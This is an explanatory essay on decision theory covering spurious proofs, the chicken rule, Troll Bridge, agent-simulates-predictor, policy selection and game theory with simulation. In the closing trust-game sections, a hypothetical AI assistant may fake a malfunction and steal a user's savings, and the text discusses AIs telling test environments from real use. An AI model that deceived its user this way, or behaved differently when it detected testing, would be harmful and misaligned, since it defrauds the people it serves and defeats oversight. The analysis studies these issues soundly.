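Trying short proofs first works in the five-and-ten problem because the true payoffs are easy to prove, but it can fail when they are harder to work out. Vladimir Slepnev explains why in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). Suppose the world runs a long, complicated calculation before it pays out the $10. Proving the true payoff then means following the calculation to the end. But a spurious proof shows that the agent never takes the $10, so it can skip the calculation. It stays about as short as before, and the agent finds it first.

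Slepnev's main example is an agent that gets its proofs from another program. The agent accepts any valid proof that one option pays a certain amount and that the alternative pays no more. The other program searches for a proof that the $5 option pays $5 and that anything else pays at most $5, and gives it to the agent if it finds one. If such a proof exists, the agent checks it and takes the $5, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists. The other program can therefore cause the agent to get $5 less than it could have, even though everything it tells the agent is true and the agent checks the proof.

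### Acting against a proof about oneself

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that blocks spurious proofs, and Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built an agent around it. The agent works in three steps:

1. If the system proves that the agent won't take some option, take that option immediately.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff for each option that the system proves would follow from taking it.
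3. Take the option with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe." Suppose the system proves that the agent won't take the $10. The agent finds the proof and takes the $10, so the system has proved something false. If the agent is an ordinary program that finishes its search, the system can also prove, step by step, that the agent does take the $10. The two statements contradict each other. So a *consistent* system, one that never proves a contradiction, never proves that the agent won't take the $10.

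Slepnev's own agent uses an oracle, and the system can't always prove that the oracle's answers are correct. His argument therefore needs the stronger assumption that the system is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true. He first wrote that a proof of "I won't take this option" would make the system inconsistent, but corrected this after a reader pointed out the difference between inconsistency and unsoundness.

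The rule also prevents the agent from proving that taking the $10 bill pays nothing. The system can prove from the world's program alone that taking it pays $10. If the system also proved that taking it pays $0, the two statements would imply that the agent doesn't take it, and a sound system can't prove that about this agent. So the agent finds the true payoffs and takes the $10. Slepnev showed that an agent of this kind also takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

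If the system is unsound, the rule can be dangerous. Suppose one option is to burn both bills, and a mistaken axiom lets the system prove that the agent won't do this. The agent then burns them immediately, without comparing the payoffs. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including "I won't take this option" for each option, so the agent takes whichever option it checks first. An agent without the rule would also make bad choices if its axioms were wrong, but it would burn the bills only after proving that burning them had a good outcome.

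Benson-Tilsen asked whether a cleverer search order could replace the rule. He showed that his kind of agent is guaranteed the best result, whatever the true payoffs are, only if it starts with the highest conceivable payoff for every option. This has the same effect as the rule. If the agent could prove that it won't take some option, it would record an impossibly good payoff for that option. It would then choose an option with such a recorded payoff, and the real payoff would show that the system was unsound.

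He isn't satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. He also thinks it's unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. An agent with the rule can never use a proof of what it will do as a shortcut, because it responds to any such proof by doing something else. It therefore has to compare its options every time.

### Small random deviations

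Another remedy is *epsilon-exploration*, the occasional random choice that ε-greedy learners make. Suppose the agent takes the $10 in 1% of cases, whatever it has proved. If it believes that the $10 pays nothing, it expects an average of 0.99 × $5 + 0.01 × $0 = $4.95, but it will actually average 0.99 × $5 + 0.01 × $10 = $5.05. Believing that the $10 pays nothing no longer makes that belief true, so the agent can't use Löb's theorem to prove it. A reader makes the same calculation, with an infinitely small probability instead of 1%, in the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an online version of part of *Embedded Agency*.

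The agent has to actually deviate, because being slightly unsure of what it will do isn't enough. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because a damaged agent would make other mistakes too. If this expectation is why it always goes left, its uncertainty hasn't helped. Being only 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem doesn't help either, since the spurious proof often still works within that 95%.

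The agent also must not be able to predict when it will deviate, because it could then treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Some deviations are irreversible. Garrabrant notes in the comments, for example, that an agent that tries everything will sometimes switch itself off.

An agent can draw the wrong conclusion even from unpredictable deviations. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. Stealing once, at random, may go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or considers it a freak event. But an applicant who concluded from this that stealing is worthwhile, and began to steal regularly, wouldn't get the job. The self-driving car company in the previous section made a similar mistake.

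The problem can also return through a proof about another agent. Garrabrant describes two agents with the same program, each choosing between $5 and $10, and a checker that takes away both payoffs if they choose differently. Suppose each agent ignores proofs about its own choice, because it could always deviate from them, and takes the $5 if its remaining proofs conflict. It can prove that the two will match, so taking the $10 should earn $10. But by Löb's theorem it can also prove that its twin takes the $5, so taking the $10 should earn nothing. The Löb argument works because a proof that the twin takes the $5 would create this conflict, and both agents would then take the $5.

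### Probabilities and Troll Bridge

An agent could also use probabilities to calculate what it should expect to get if it takes the $10. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, this calculation divides zero by zero. The answer is undefined, so the agent may assign any value to taking the $10.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how this can go wrong in *logical induction*, a method that assigns probabilities to unproved statements by letting simulated traders bet on them. A trader can bet that the $10 will pay badly if the agent takes it. This lowers the agent's estimate, so the agent takes the $5 instead. The bet is then void, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round. The agents of Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this in repeated choices because they would have to test the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect $10", and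 every test would confirm it.

The obvious way to extend Nesov's rule to an agent that uses probabilities is to have it take any option to which it assigns probability zero. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat that this isn't enough. An agent gets 10 points for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for wading through the stream instead. If it crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

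In the first version, the agent takes the option with the highest payoff it can prove, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and its proof system is inconsistent. The agent understandably doesn't cross, because by Gödel's result a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove that crossing is safe.

In the second version, the agent weighs probabilities. It crosses if its probability of crossing is zero and stays if its probability of staying is zero. Otherwise it takes the option with the higher expected payoff, and it stays if they are equal. It is certain of everything that its system can prove. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because its probability of crossing was zero. The agent can reason as follows:

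1. Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10, and suppose I cross.
2. I was then certain that crossing would lead to −10, so I didn't cross for the expected payoff, since staying is worth 0.
3. The only other reason for me to cross is that my probability of crossing was zero.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. Therefore, if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10.
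6. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing leads to −10.

So the agent stays. If it had estimated a 1% chance that it would be crossing for a dumb reason, crossing would have been worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 points. Demski notes that the agent would still refuse if the penalty for the explosion were only a millionth of a point, because it is certain that the bridge will blow up if it crosses. He considers this an outright mistake, and that seems right, since the agent could have crossed safely.

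One reader thought the argument in the first version was sane. On this reader's account, an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which would mean that its system is inconsistent, so it had better not cross. Demski replies with a chess example. A player who thinks "I would have to be mad to make this move, so I would also play the rest of the game badly" may avoid a good move only because it looks mad, and it may look mad only because they avoid it. The player should work out what the move leads to before deciding whether it is mad.

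The second version assumes logical omniscience. Demski believes the argument needs only an agent that accepts the proofs it sees and eventually sees this one. Other readers objected that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to an agent whose search can prove only finitely many things. Critch's version of the theorem for limited searches weakens this objection, but that version applies only above the threshold.

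Random deviations don't help here, because the troll counts crossing at random as crossing for a dumb reason and blows up the bridge. Demski reports that an agent using logical induction may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, until it finds the proof and never crosses again. An ordinary learning program that doesn't reason about proofs can keep crossing if it starts by expecting good results.

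Demski doesn't offer a solution. Agents without a rule like Nesov's are vulnerable to ordinary spurious proofs, which he thinks are much more common than trolls, but agents with the rule fail at Troll Bridge. He considers that Troll Bridge may be too hard and that some agents may always be vulnerable to it. The rule seems worth including in an agent's design if the proof system is reliable and nobody punishes the agent for using the rule.

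### When the search has a price

None of these works penalizes the agent for searching for a proof. The analysis below, which isn't taken from them, adds a penalty for computation to the five-and-ten problem.

Searching leaves the first agent worse off. It takes the $10 by default, so it gets $10 if it doesn't search at all, but only $5 minus the charge if it searches for long enough.

Suppose an agent saves effort by acting on the first proof it finds that compares the two bills. Suppose also that the world's calculation is long, as in Slepnev's example, so that the agent would find a spurious proof after one minute and the genuine one after 31 minutes. It stops after one minute and, at 10 cents a minute, ends up with $4.90. Allowing it an hour instead of five minutes makes no difference, because it never uses the extra time. If it found the genuine proof first, it would end up with $6.90,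 even if that still took 31 minutes.

By the rule from the first section, stopping at the first proof is worthwhile only if it saves more than the expected loss from errors. Here that loss is $5 times the probability that the first proof is spurious and favors the wrong bill. The agent can't estimate this probability from its own record, because acting on a spurious proof makes its conclusion true. The designer has to estimate it instead, by running the world with each choice fixed in advance and seeing which pays more.

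A longer search can help an agent that follows Nesov's rule, but only if the agent extends the right part of it. Suppose it looks for payoffs among all proofs of up to *N* characters, and finds one proof that the $10 bill pays $0 and another that it pays $10. Joined together, they prove that the agent won't take the $10. Critch notes that combining two proofs takes only a fixed number of extra characters, so the combined proof has at most

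2*N* + *k*

characters, where *k* is a constant. If the agent first checks every proof up to that length for "I won't take this option", it will have found the combined proof and taken the $10 already. As before, this can't happen if the system is consistent. The agent therefore never finds two different payoffs for the same option, and if a proof of the true payoff fits within *N* characters, it finds the true one. Extending the search for payoffs then helps if the honest proof was just out of reach.

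If the agent extends only the search for payoffs, the check may miss a spurious proof. Garrabrant warns of a similar gap. A search that doesn't draw every conclusion from what it has proved might prove "I take the $5, and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the $5". The rule wouldn't apply to the longer statement, but the agent could still use that statement to complete a spurious proof.

The full check is expensive because doubling the length of the proofs squares the number of possible texts. If the search for payoffs covers a million texts, the check has to cover at least a trillion. At one cent per million texts, the agent pays one cent for the search and at least $10,000 for the check, all to avoid a mistake that would cost it $5.

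Benson-Tilsen mentions a method that takes much less computation. The agent can work out how much a simple program that always takes the $10 would get, instead of what follows if the agent itself takes the $10. The answer doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the agent can't make a false answer true by acting on it, and no check is needed. He didn't use this method, because he wanted to study agents that can recognize copies of themselves, such as a twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent choosing only between two bills has no copies to recognize, so it can use this method and take the $10.

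## Newcomb's problem when the agent can out-compute the predictor

The agent in the five-and-ten problem finds a forecast of its own choice and acts on it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent with a powerful enough computer could do something similar by working out what the predictor must have forecast. In April 2010, the computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a version of the problem in which an agent does this and gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Slepnev published it as *agent simulates predictor* in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). Drescher credited Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, and others who had already discussed the same difficulty in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

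Drescher's predictor doesn't run the agent's program. It knows how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has, and reasons from that. The agent follows updateless decision theory and has enough power to simulate the predictor in full. Then:

1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns the forecast.
2. The agent is now certain of the forecast, and it stays certain whichever option it considers.
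3. With the contents of the opaque box settled, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can work out steps 1 to 3 without simulating anything, because they lead to the same choice whatever the forecast is. It forecasts "both" and leaves the opaque box empty.
5. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

Neither side gets a fact wrong. An agent too slow to run the simulation would treat the forecast as depending on its own choice and take one box. If the predictor knew this, it would put the million in the opaque box.

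Like the friend in the argument for two-boxing, Drescher's agent can see into the opaque box, and the predictor knows that it will look. The agent would take both boxes whichever forecast it read, so "both" is the only forecast that can be correct.

Better prediction can also be a handicap in bargaining. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. One player is a human, and the other is an agent that can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows only that the agent is a very good predictor, so they write 9 and trust the agent to foresee it. The agent does, and writes 1 because any higher number would pay nothing, so the human gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

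### Two cases with the proof systems swapped

In Slepnev's formal model, the agent has more computing time, but the predictor has stronger axioms, which let it prove that the agent's proof system is sound. Two cases from 2014 show how much the outcome depends on which side has the stronger axioms. In each, one side uses Peano arithmetic and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, but Peano arithmetic can't even prove that ZFC is consistent.

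Both cases use the same lemma. Take a program that answers either "one" or "both", and suppose ZFC has a short proof that it finishes within *N* steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of

the program answers "one" ↔ Peano arithmetic proves that it answers "one".

If the program answers "one", Peano arithmetic can prove that it does by writing out the run step by step. Conversely, if Peano arithmetic proves that the program answers "one", then the program does, because Peano arithmetic is sound. ZFC can prove both implications without following the run. The length of its proof grows only with the logarithm of *N*, so a short proof can establish something about a very long computation.

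In the first case, the agent has the stronger axioms. The predictor searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic of what the agent will do, and fills the opaque box if it proves that the agent will take only that box. The agent searches for proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length. It looks first for a proof that one of its options pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the option in the first proof it finds.

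By the lemma, ZFC can prove that the agent takes one box exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that it does, which is exactly when the predictor fills the box. So ZFC has a short proof of "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000". The agent doesn't find a proof of a higher payoff first. If ZFC proved that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, the agent would take both, the predictor would find this out and leave the box empty, and the agent would get only $1,000. ZFC could prove each of these steps, so it would be inconsistent. The agent therefore takes one box, and the predictor, which can follow the agent's whole run, fills that box.

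In the second case, the two sides swap. The predictor searches ZFC for proofs up to a set length, and the agent searches Peano arithmetic with enough time to follow everything the predictor does. The lemma now applies to the predictor, so ZFC can prove that the predictor fills the box exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that it does. The predictor can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose I fill the box. Peano arithmetic proves this, so it also proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. That is the first payoff the agent looks for, so it takes both.
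2. Suppose I leave the box empty. Peano arithmetic proves this too, so it proves that taking both boxes pays $1,000. The agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes both.
3. Either way, the agent takes both.

These proofs are short, so the predictor finds them in time and leaves the box empty. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* gives the same argument for players that consult oracles instead of searching for proofs of limited length.

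An agent that can out-compute the predictor knows what the forecast is, rather than only that it will match whatever the agent chooses. This knowledge gives the agent a reason to take both boxes, which costs it $999,000.

One objection to the second case is that the agent's proof system can't prove that the predictor's is consistent. If ZFC were inconsistent, it would prove both "the agent takes one box" and "the agent takes both", and the predictor would act on whichever proof it found first. An agent that can't rule this out has no proof that the forecast depends on its choice, so two-boxing may be the right response. The same objection applies to Slepnev's model. But the objection doesn't fully explain the agent's reasoning. If the agent were merely unsure how its choice and the forecast were connected, it shouldn't be able to prove what taking one box pays. Yet it can prove that taking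 one box pays $0 and can't prove that it pays $1,000,000. This resembles a spurious proof, since the box is empty only because the agent takes both.

Giving the agent the missing axiom would not help. A commenter on Slepnev's post points out that if each side assumed the other's consistency, each could prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's result both systems would be inconsistent. The commenter suggests the predictor's advantage in knowledge may therefore be unfair.

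### Choosing a policy before looking

Nesov suggested that the agent could decide quickly, using a small part of its computing power, instead of simulating the predictor. The predictor would then have a chance to follow the agent's reasoning. The agent would look for a proof that the predictor will expect one box *if* the agent takes one box, and act on that proof before it could learn the actual forecast.

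A more general way to decide early is *policy selection*, in which the agent compares whole policies instead of single actions. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this can only help. An agent that selects policies can always pick the one that responds to each observation as an ordinary agent would, but an ordinary agent can't choose as a policy selector would, because it has already taken its observations into account by the time it chooses.

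Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, treats the results of computations like observations. His agent uses logical induction, so its beliefs about mathematical facts improve the longer it calculates. Suppose it has time for *n* stages of calculation. It stops briefly at a much earlier stage, *f*(*n*), and selects

best policy = argmax over *p* of E_*f*(*n*)(*U* | the agent follows *p*),

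where *U* is the payoff and E_*f*(*n*) is the expected value according to the agent's beliefs at that stage. A policy here is a program that takes the agent's beliefs at stage *n* and names an option. Demski suggests log *n* as one possible value of *f*(*n*). With a million stages, the agent would select its policy after about 14 and then calculate for the rest of the time.

Now suppose the predictor stops calculating at a stage between *f*(*n*) and *n*. When the agent selects its policy, it can't yet compute the forecast, but it can tell that the forecast will probably match the policy. The policy of taking one box, whatever the agent finds out later, therefore looks best. The predictor has time to repeat this selection, so it learns the policy and fills the box. By stage *n* the agent can calculate that the box is full and that taking both would bring in another $1,000, but its policy is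 to take only one.

The best policy depends on how the predictor uses its forecast. If it fills the box whenever it predicts at least a 95% chance that the agent will take only that box, the agent does best to take one box just over 95% of the time, which earns an average of about $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to that chance, taking both boxes one time in a hundred gains the agent $10 on average but reduces the amount in the box by $10,000, so the agent should always take just one.

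### How early is early enough?

Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick", because it works only for suitable values of *f*(*n*), which the theory doesn't specify. If the agent selects its policy too late, it already knows the forecast and takes both boxes. If it selects too early, its beliefs are still chaotic, and it may commit to a foolish policy. His results hold in the limit as *n* grows, so an agent with a particular computer can't use them to determine when to stop and choose.

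He illustrates the trade-off with *counterfactual mugging*. In a version with invented amounts, a reliable predictor looks at a digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks you for $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid had the digit been even. Before you know the digit, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once you know that the digit is even, paying only loses you $100.

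An agent that selects its policy before it can compute the digit will pay. If the digit is the trillionth, the agent has plenty of time to think about other things first, but if it is the third, the agent would have to select its policy before it could do simple arithmetic, when it couldn't yet judge policies at all. Demski accepts this as a trade-off, since an agent that wants to commit before learning easier facts has to take more absurd possibilities seriously.

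Readers proposed ways around the difficulty. Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use a still earlier stage to decide how to select its policy. Martín Soto replied that more levels give some protection, but the earliest level still makes silly decisions. On his account, "too early" means that the agent hasn't learned enough, and "too late" means that it has learned too much. No general rule can separate the two unless the agent already knows which information it should ignore. Stuart Armstrong suggested watching for such problems from the beginning and deciding as soon as one appears, but Demski answered that the agent's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognize one.

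Soto's argument seems right, but a designer still has to work out which problems the agent is likely to face. If most predictors it meets can follow a few seconds of its reasoning, the agent should settle its policy toward them within those seconds. An agent that expects no predictors, however, does worse by committing early.

Committing first can also go wrong when the other player does the same. In the number game, an agent that settled on 5 before simulating anyone would get $5 against a human who knew this, because 5 would then be the human's best reply. But if the human has already written 9, both get nothing. They also get nothing if each commits to 9, hoping the other will give way.

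### Is the problem fair, and is two-boxing a mistake?

Some readers of Slepnev's post thought the problem ill-posed. One argued that a predictor should be allowed to respond only to what an agent does in each situation, not to the theory that produces its choices. Chris Leong's 2019 post *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* raised a similar doubt. No agent can do well in every problem, since a game could punish every agent except those that choose options alphabetically. Defenders of one-boxing usually reply that Newcomb's problem is different because the prediction depends only on which boxes you take, not on how you decide. Leong points out that this defense doesn't cover a weak predictor, because when two agents both take one box, the predictor may recognize this only in the one with the simpler program.

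The replies disagreed about whether agent simulates predictor is a fair problem. One respondent had defined three roughly equivalent classes of fair problems and found that it fit none of them. Another thought it fair if the predictor can learn from a long series of similar choices, because the predictor will then come to expect what the agent regularly does, regardless of the agent's source code. A third saw no reason to exclude a problem that resembles real bargaining and doesn't look impossible to solve.

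Whether an agent might face the problem matters more than whether the problem is fair. A bank may refuse an honest borrower a loan because it can't follow their accounts, and even if that is unfair, the borrower would do well to simplify them. The weak predictor rewards any agent whose one-boxing it can verify, whereas the game for alphabetical choosers penalizes a particular method of choosing.

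The view that two-boxing is correct is harder to dismiss. A causal decision theorist would take both boxes even without knowing the forecast, so the simulation changes nothing for them. Pollock (2009), in *A Resource-Bounded Agent Addresses the Newcomb Problem*, argues that the standard arguments for both answers are incomplete, and that considering how the predictor makes its prediction supports a form of causal decision theory. Once Drescher's agent has found that the opaque box is empty, taking only that box would get it nothing. One can still criticize the agent's way of deciding, which the predictor took into account before the agent looked.

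Even a causal theorist has a reason to take one box if the choice is repeated. Suppose the predictor always expects the agent to do what it did last time. Taking both boxes then gains $1,000 now and loses $1,000,000 in the next round, so it pays only if a dollar in the next round is worth less than a tenth of a cent today. This reason disappears if everyone knows which round is the last, as does the reason to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

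### Would a charge for computation help?

Charging for computation might make the harmful simulation of the predictor too expensive, but it doesn't solve the problem in Halpern and Pass's machine games. Payoffs in these games depend only on outputs and charges, and nobody reads a program and fills a box accordingly. If the contents of the box don't depend on which program the agent chooses, the best program takes both boxes without thinking. Its computation charge is no higher than that of a program that takes a single box, and it earns $1,000 more.

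So we have to add the predictor to the game. The *limited predictor problem*, from 2012, supplies a suitable rule. The predictor runs the agent's program for up to *N* steps. It fills the opaque box if the program answers "one" within that time, and leaves it empty if the program answers "both" or hasn't finished. A program's payoff is then

$1,000,000 × *F* + $1,000 × *B* − charge,

where *F* is 1 if the predictor fills the box and 0 if it doesn't, and *B* is 1 if the program takes both boxes and 0 if it takes one.

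Let *N* be a million steps and the charge $1 per million steps. These numbers and the analysis that follows extend the published games. A program that simulates the predictor has to run for more than a million steps, because the predictor runs that program for up to a million steps. Suppose the program needs 1.1 million.

| Program | Opaque box | Payoff before charge | Charge | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
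| Always takes one box | Full | $1,000,000 | almost $0 | about $1,000,000 |
| Always takes both | Empty | $1,000 | almost $0 | about $1,000 |
| Simulates the predictor, then takes both | Empty | $1,000 | $1.10 | $998.90 |
| Simulates the predictor, then takes one | Empty | $0 | $1.10 | −$1.10 |

No deterministic program can beat "Always take one box." If a program finishes within a million steps, the forecast is correct, so the program earns at most $1,000,000. If it takes longer, the box is empty and the program earns at most $1,000. "Always take one box" also has the lowest possible charge.

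That program would win even if computation were free, because the agent chooses its program before the predictor reads it. If the agent chose afterward, "always take both" would be better at any charge. The charge for computation makes simulation slightly less attractive, but it doesn't favor one box over both, since the two constant programs incur the same charge. For Drescher's agent, a charge too high to pay would have the same effect as a slower computer, keeping the agent from learning the forecast, and the agent would then take one box.

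Ordinary reasoning can also take too long for this predictor. Suppose the agent, unlike the constant program, needs a proof that taking one box pays $1,000,000, and *N* is a number of 1,000 random binary digits. A description of the game has to include *N*, so any proof about the game is more than 1,000 binary digits long. Checking every text of that length takes more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which is more than *N*, so the predictor gives up before the agent finishes. If *N* is very large but has a short definition, such as a tower of exponents, the agent can find the proof in time, as long as it also tracks how long it has been running.

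Programmers have used the same advantage of simple programs in a tournament. In AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalls a Prisoner's Dilemma contest between programs that could read each other's code. Many entrants cooperated if the other program contained a particular string meaning "I will cooperate with you", and defected otherwise. A program could contain the string and defect anyway, and Filan doubts that the check makes sense on close inspection. But he thinks such simple checks can be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation on the other's code. "Always take one box" is safer to trust because it is short enough for a weak predictor to read in full.

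The charge does matter if the predictor treats slow programs differently. One reader of Slepnev's post complained that the problem doesn't specify what happens when the predictor fails to reach a conclusion. Suppose it fills the box in that case. A program can then waste a million steps, take both boxes and collect $1,001,000 minus a charge of about $1. "Always take one box" would be the best program again only if outlasting the predictor cost more than $1,000. At $1 per million steps, the predictor would need to run the program for more than a billion steps.

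## Paying to predict another player: the trust game

The predictor in Newcomb's problem follows a fixed rule and never pays for a forecast. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a predictor who is also a player and has to decide whether a forecast is worth its price.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. The company Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If she accepts and the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which she and Bobble split equally. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to defect, which means faking a malfunction and siphoning off all $150,000. If Alice walks out instead of accepting, neither side gains or loses anything.

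As things stand, Alice and Bobble don't do business. Once Alice has handed over her savings, Bobble gets $150,000 if its AI defects and $25,000 if it cooperates, so Alice expects the AI to defect and walks out.

Bobble therefore shares part of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can now hire a programmer to run the AI in a closed test environment and learn what it is going to do. The AI either can't tell whether she has done this or can't react to it, so unlike Ismael's box, it can't act against the forecast. After a simulation, Alice hands over the money only if the AI is going to cooperate. The payoffs are as follows, in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

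| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

### Why both sides randomize

If Alice always simulated, Bobble would do best with an AI that always cooperates, but then Alice could save $7,000 by trusting it blindly. If she always trusted it blindly, Bobble would do best with an AI that defects. So in any equilibrium in which they do business, both sides must randomize, and a player randomizes only between options that pay equally well on average.

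Let *d* be the probability that the AI defects. For Alice, trusting blindly and simulating pay the same when

25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 25(1 − *d*) − 7.

She gets the $25,000 from a cooperating AI either way, so those terms cancel. What remains is 100*d* = 7, or *d* = 7/100.

Let *t* be the probability that Alice trusts blindly, and suppose she simulates the rest of the time. Cooperating then earns Bobble $25,000 for certain, because Alice hands her money to a cooperating AI whether or not she simulates it first. Defecting earns $150,000, but only if she trusts blindly. The two pay the same when

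150*t* = 25,

which gives *t* = 1/6. Alice therefore simulates with probability 5/6.

On average, Alice gains 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250 compared with walking out, and Bobble gains $25,000. The AI steals her savings only when it defects and she trusts it blindly, which happens about one time in 86.

The game still has a bad equilibrium, in which Alice walks out without simulating. Bobble then gets nothing, no matter what its AI would have done, so it has no reason to change the AI. Alice has no reason to pay for a simulation if 25(1 − *d*) − 7 ≤ 0, which means the AI would defect at least 72% of the time. Simulation makes this equilibrium harder to sustain, since a defection rate of 20% was enough to keep Alice away when she couldn't simulate.

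### What a simulation is worth

Kovařík and colleagues define the *value of information of simulation* as the value, before the price, of knowing the other player's action in advance. It works like the value of the stock forecast to Halpern and Pass's investor. If the other player takes action *b* with probability *P*(*b*), and *u*(*a*, *b*) is the simulator's payoff from answering it with *a*, the value is

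*V* = Σ over *b* of *P*(*b*) × [max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *b*)] − max over *a* of [Σ over *b* of *P*(*b*) *u*(*a*, *b*)].

In the first term, the simulator picks the best reply to each action, and in the second, one reply has to do for all of them. For Alice, as long as trusting blindly is better than walking out,

*V* = 25(1 − *d*) − [25(1 − *d*) − 100*d*] = 100*d*.

At *d* = 7/100 this is 7, exactly the price.

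Simulating gives Alice the payoff of her best option without it, plus *V*, minus the price *c*. She should therefore never simulate if *V* is less than *c*, and always simulate if it is more. It can be rational for her to sometimes simulate and sometimes not only if *V* = *c*.

In the prime game, the value of a forecast depended on the friend's accuracy, but here it depends on how often Bobble's AI defects. In equilibrium, the AI defects just often enough to make a simulation worth its price, so Alice earns $16,250 on average whether she buys one or trusts blindly. She still benefits from being able to simulate, because that possibility gives Bobble a reason to make its AI cooperate 93% of the time.

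One might expect Alice to simulate more often if the price falls, but she doesn't:

| Price of simulating | AI defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |

Alice has to simulate at a rate that makes Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Bobble doesn't pay for the simulation, so that rate depends on its payoff from defecting and not on the simulation's price. If defecting earned Bobble $300,000, Alice could trust it without simulating only one time in twelve. A lower price makes Bobble defect less often, because in this equilibrium a simulation must be worth exactly its price to Alice, and it is worth less to her when Bobble defects less. If the price is above $20,000, this equilibrium disappears,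 because a simulation is never worth more than that to her.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally. As the price changes, the simulator's strategy stays the same and the other player's probabilities change linearly, except at a finite number of prices where the equilibrium can change abruptly.

### Who gains from simulation

Simulation helps both players if a lack of trust is all that keeps them from cooperating. Kovařík and colleagues call a game a *generalized trust game* if letting the simulated player publicly commit to an action before the other player moves would make every equilibrium better for both players than any equilibrium of the original game. They prove that, apart from some cases with ties, cheap enough simulation adds an equilibrium to any such game that is better for both players than all the original ones.

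In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit from simulation. For example, if each player picks a number from 1 to *N* and the simulator wins when the numbers match, a simulator who can see the other's number wins every time.

More surprisingly, the ability to simulate can hurt the simulator and help the other player. In the following game, the player who chooses the row can simulate the one who chooses the column, and the row player's payoff comes first:

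| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, left is better for the column player whatever the row player does, so the row player chooses down and gets 2, while the column player gets 1. If simulation is free, there is a second equilibrium in which the column player chooses right, expecting the row player to simulate, discover this and choose up. The row player then gets 1 and the column player gets 2. The row player's ability to simulate lets the column player credibly commit to right, even though the row player doesn't have to simulate.

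Simulation can also harm both players. Suppose two people can found a company that earns each of them 100. The second then protects the profits with a four-letter password. The first could guess at it and steal the money, but with 456,976 possible passwords and prison for a wrong guess, it isn't worth trying. If the first person can cheaply simulate the second's choice of password, the theft will succeed. The second foresees this and refuses to join, so neither earns the 100.

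In some games, both players do best when simulation has a cost, but one low enough that it is still worth using. Kovařík and colleagues prove that working out whether simulation will help is computationally hard in general. But when the cost of simulation is low and the game's payoffs contain no coincidences, a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

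All of this assumes that Alice simulates the AI she will actually deal with, but Bobble could give her fake source code or change the code after sharing it. The AI must also be unable to tell the test from the real transaction. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to ensure as AI systems become more capable.

### When the AI can randomize unpredictably

In the first model, Alice learns exactly what the AI will do, even if it chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) assumes instead that she learns only the probability of each action. If the AI decides by tossing a coin that nobody can predict, a simulation shows that it will toss the coin but not how the coin will land.

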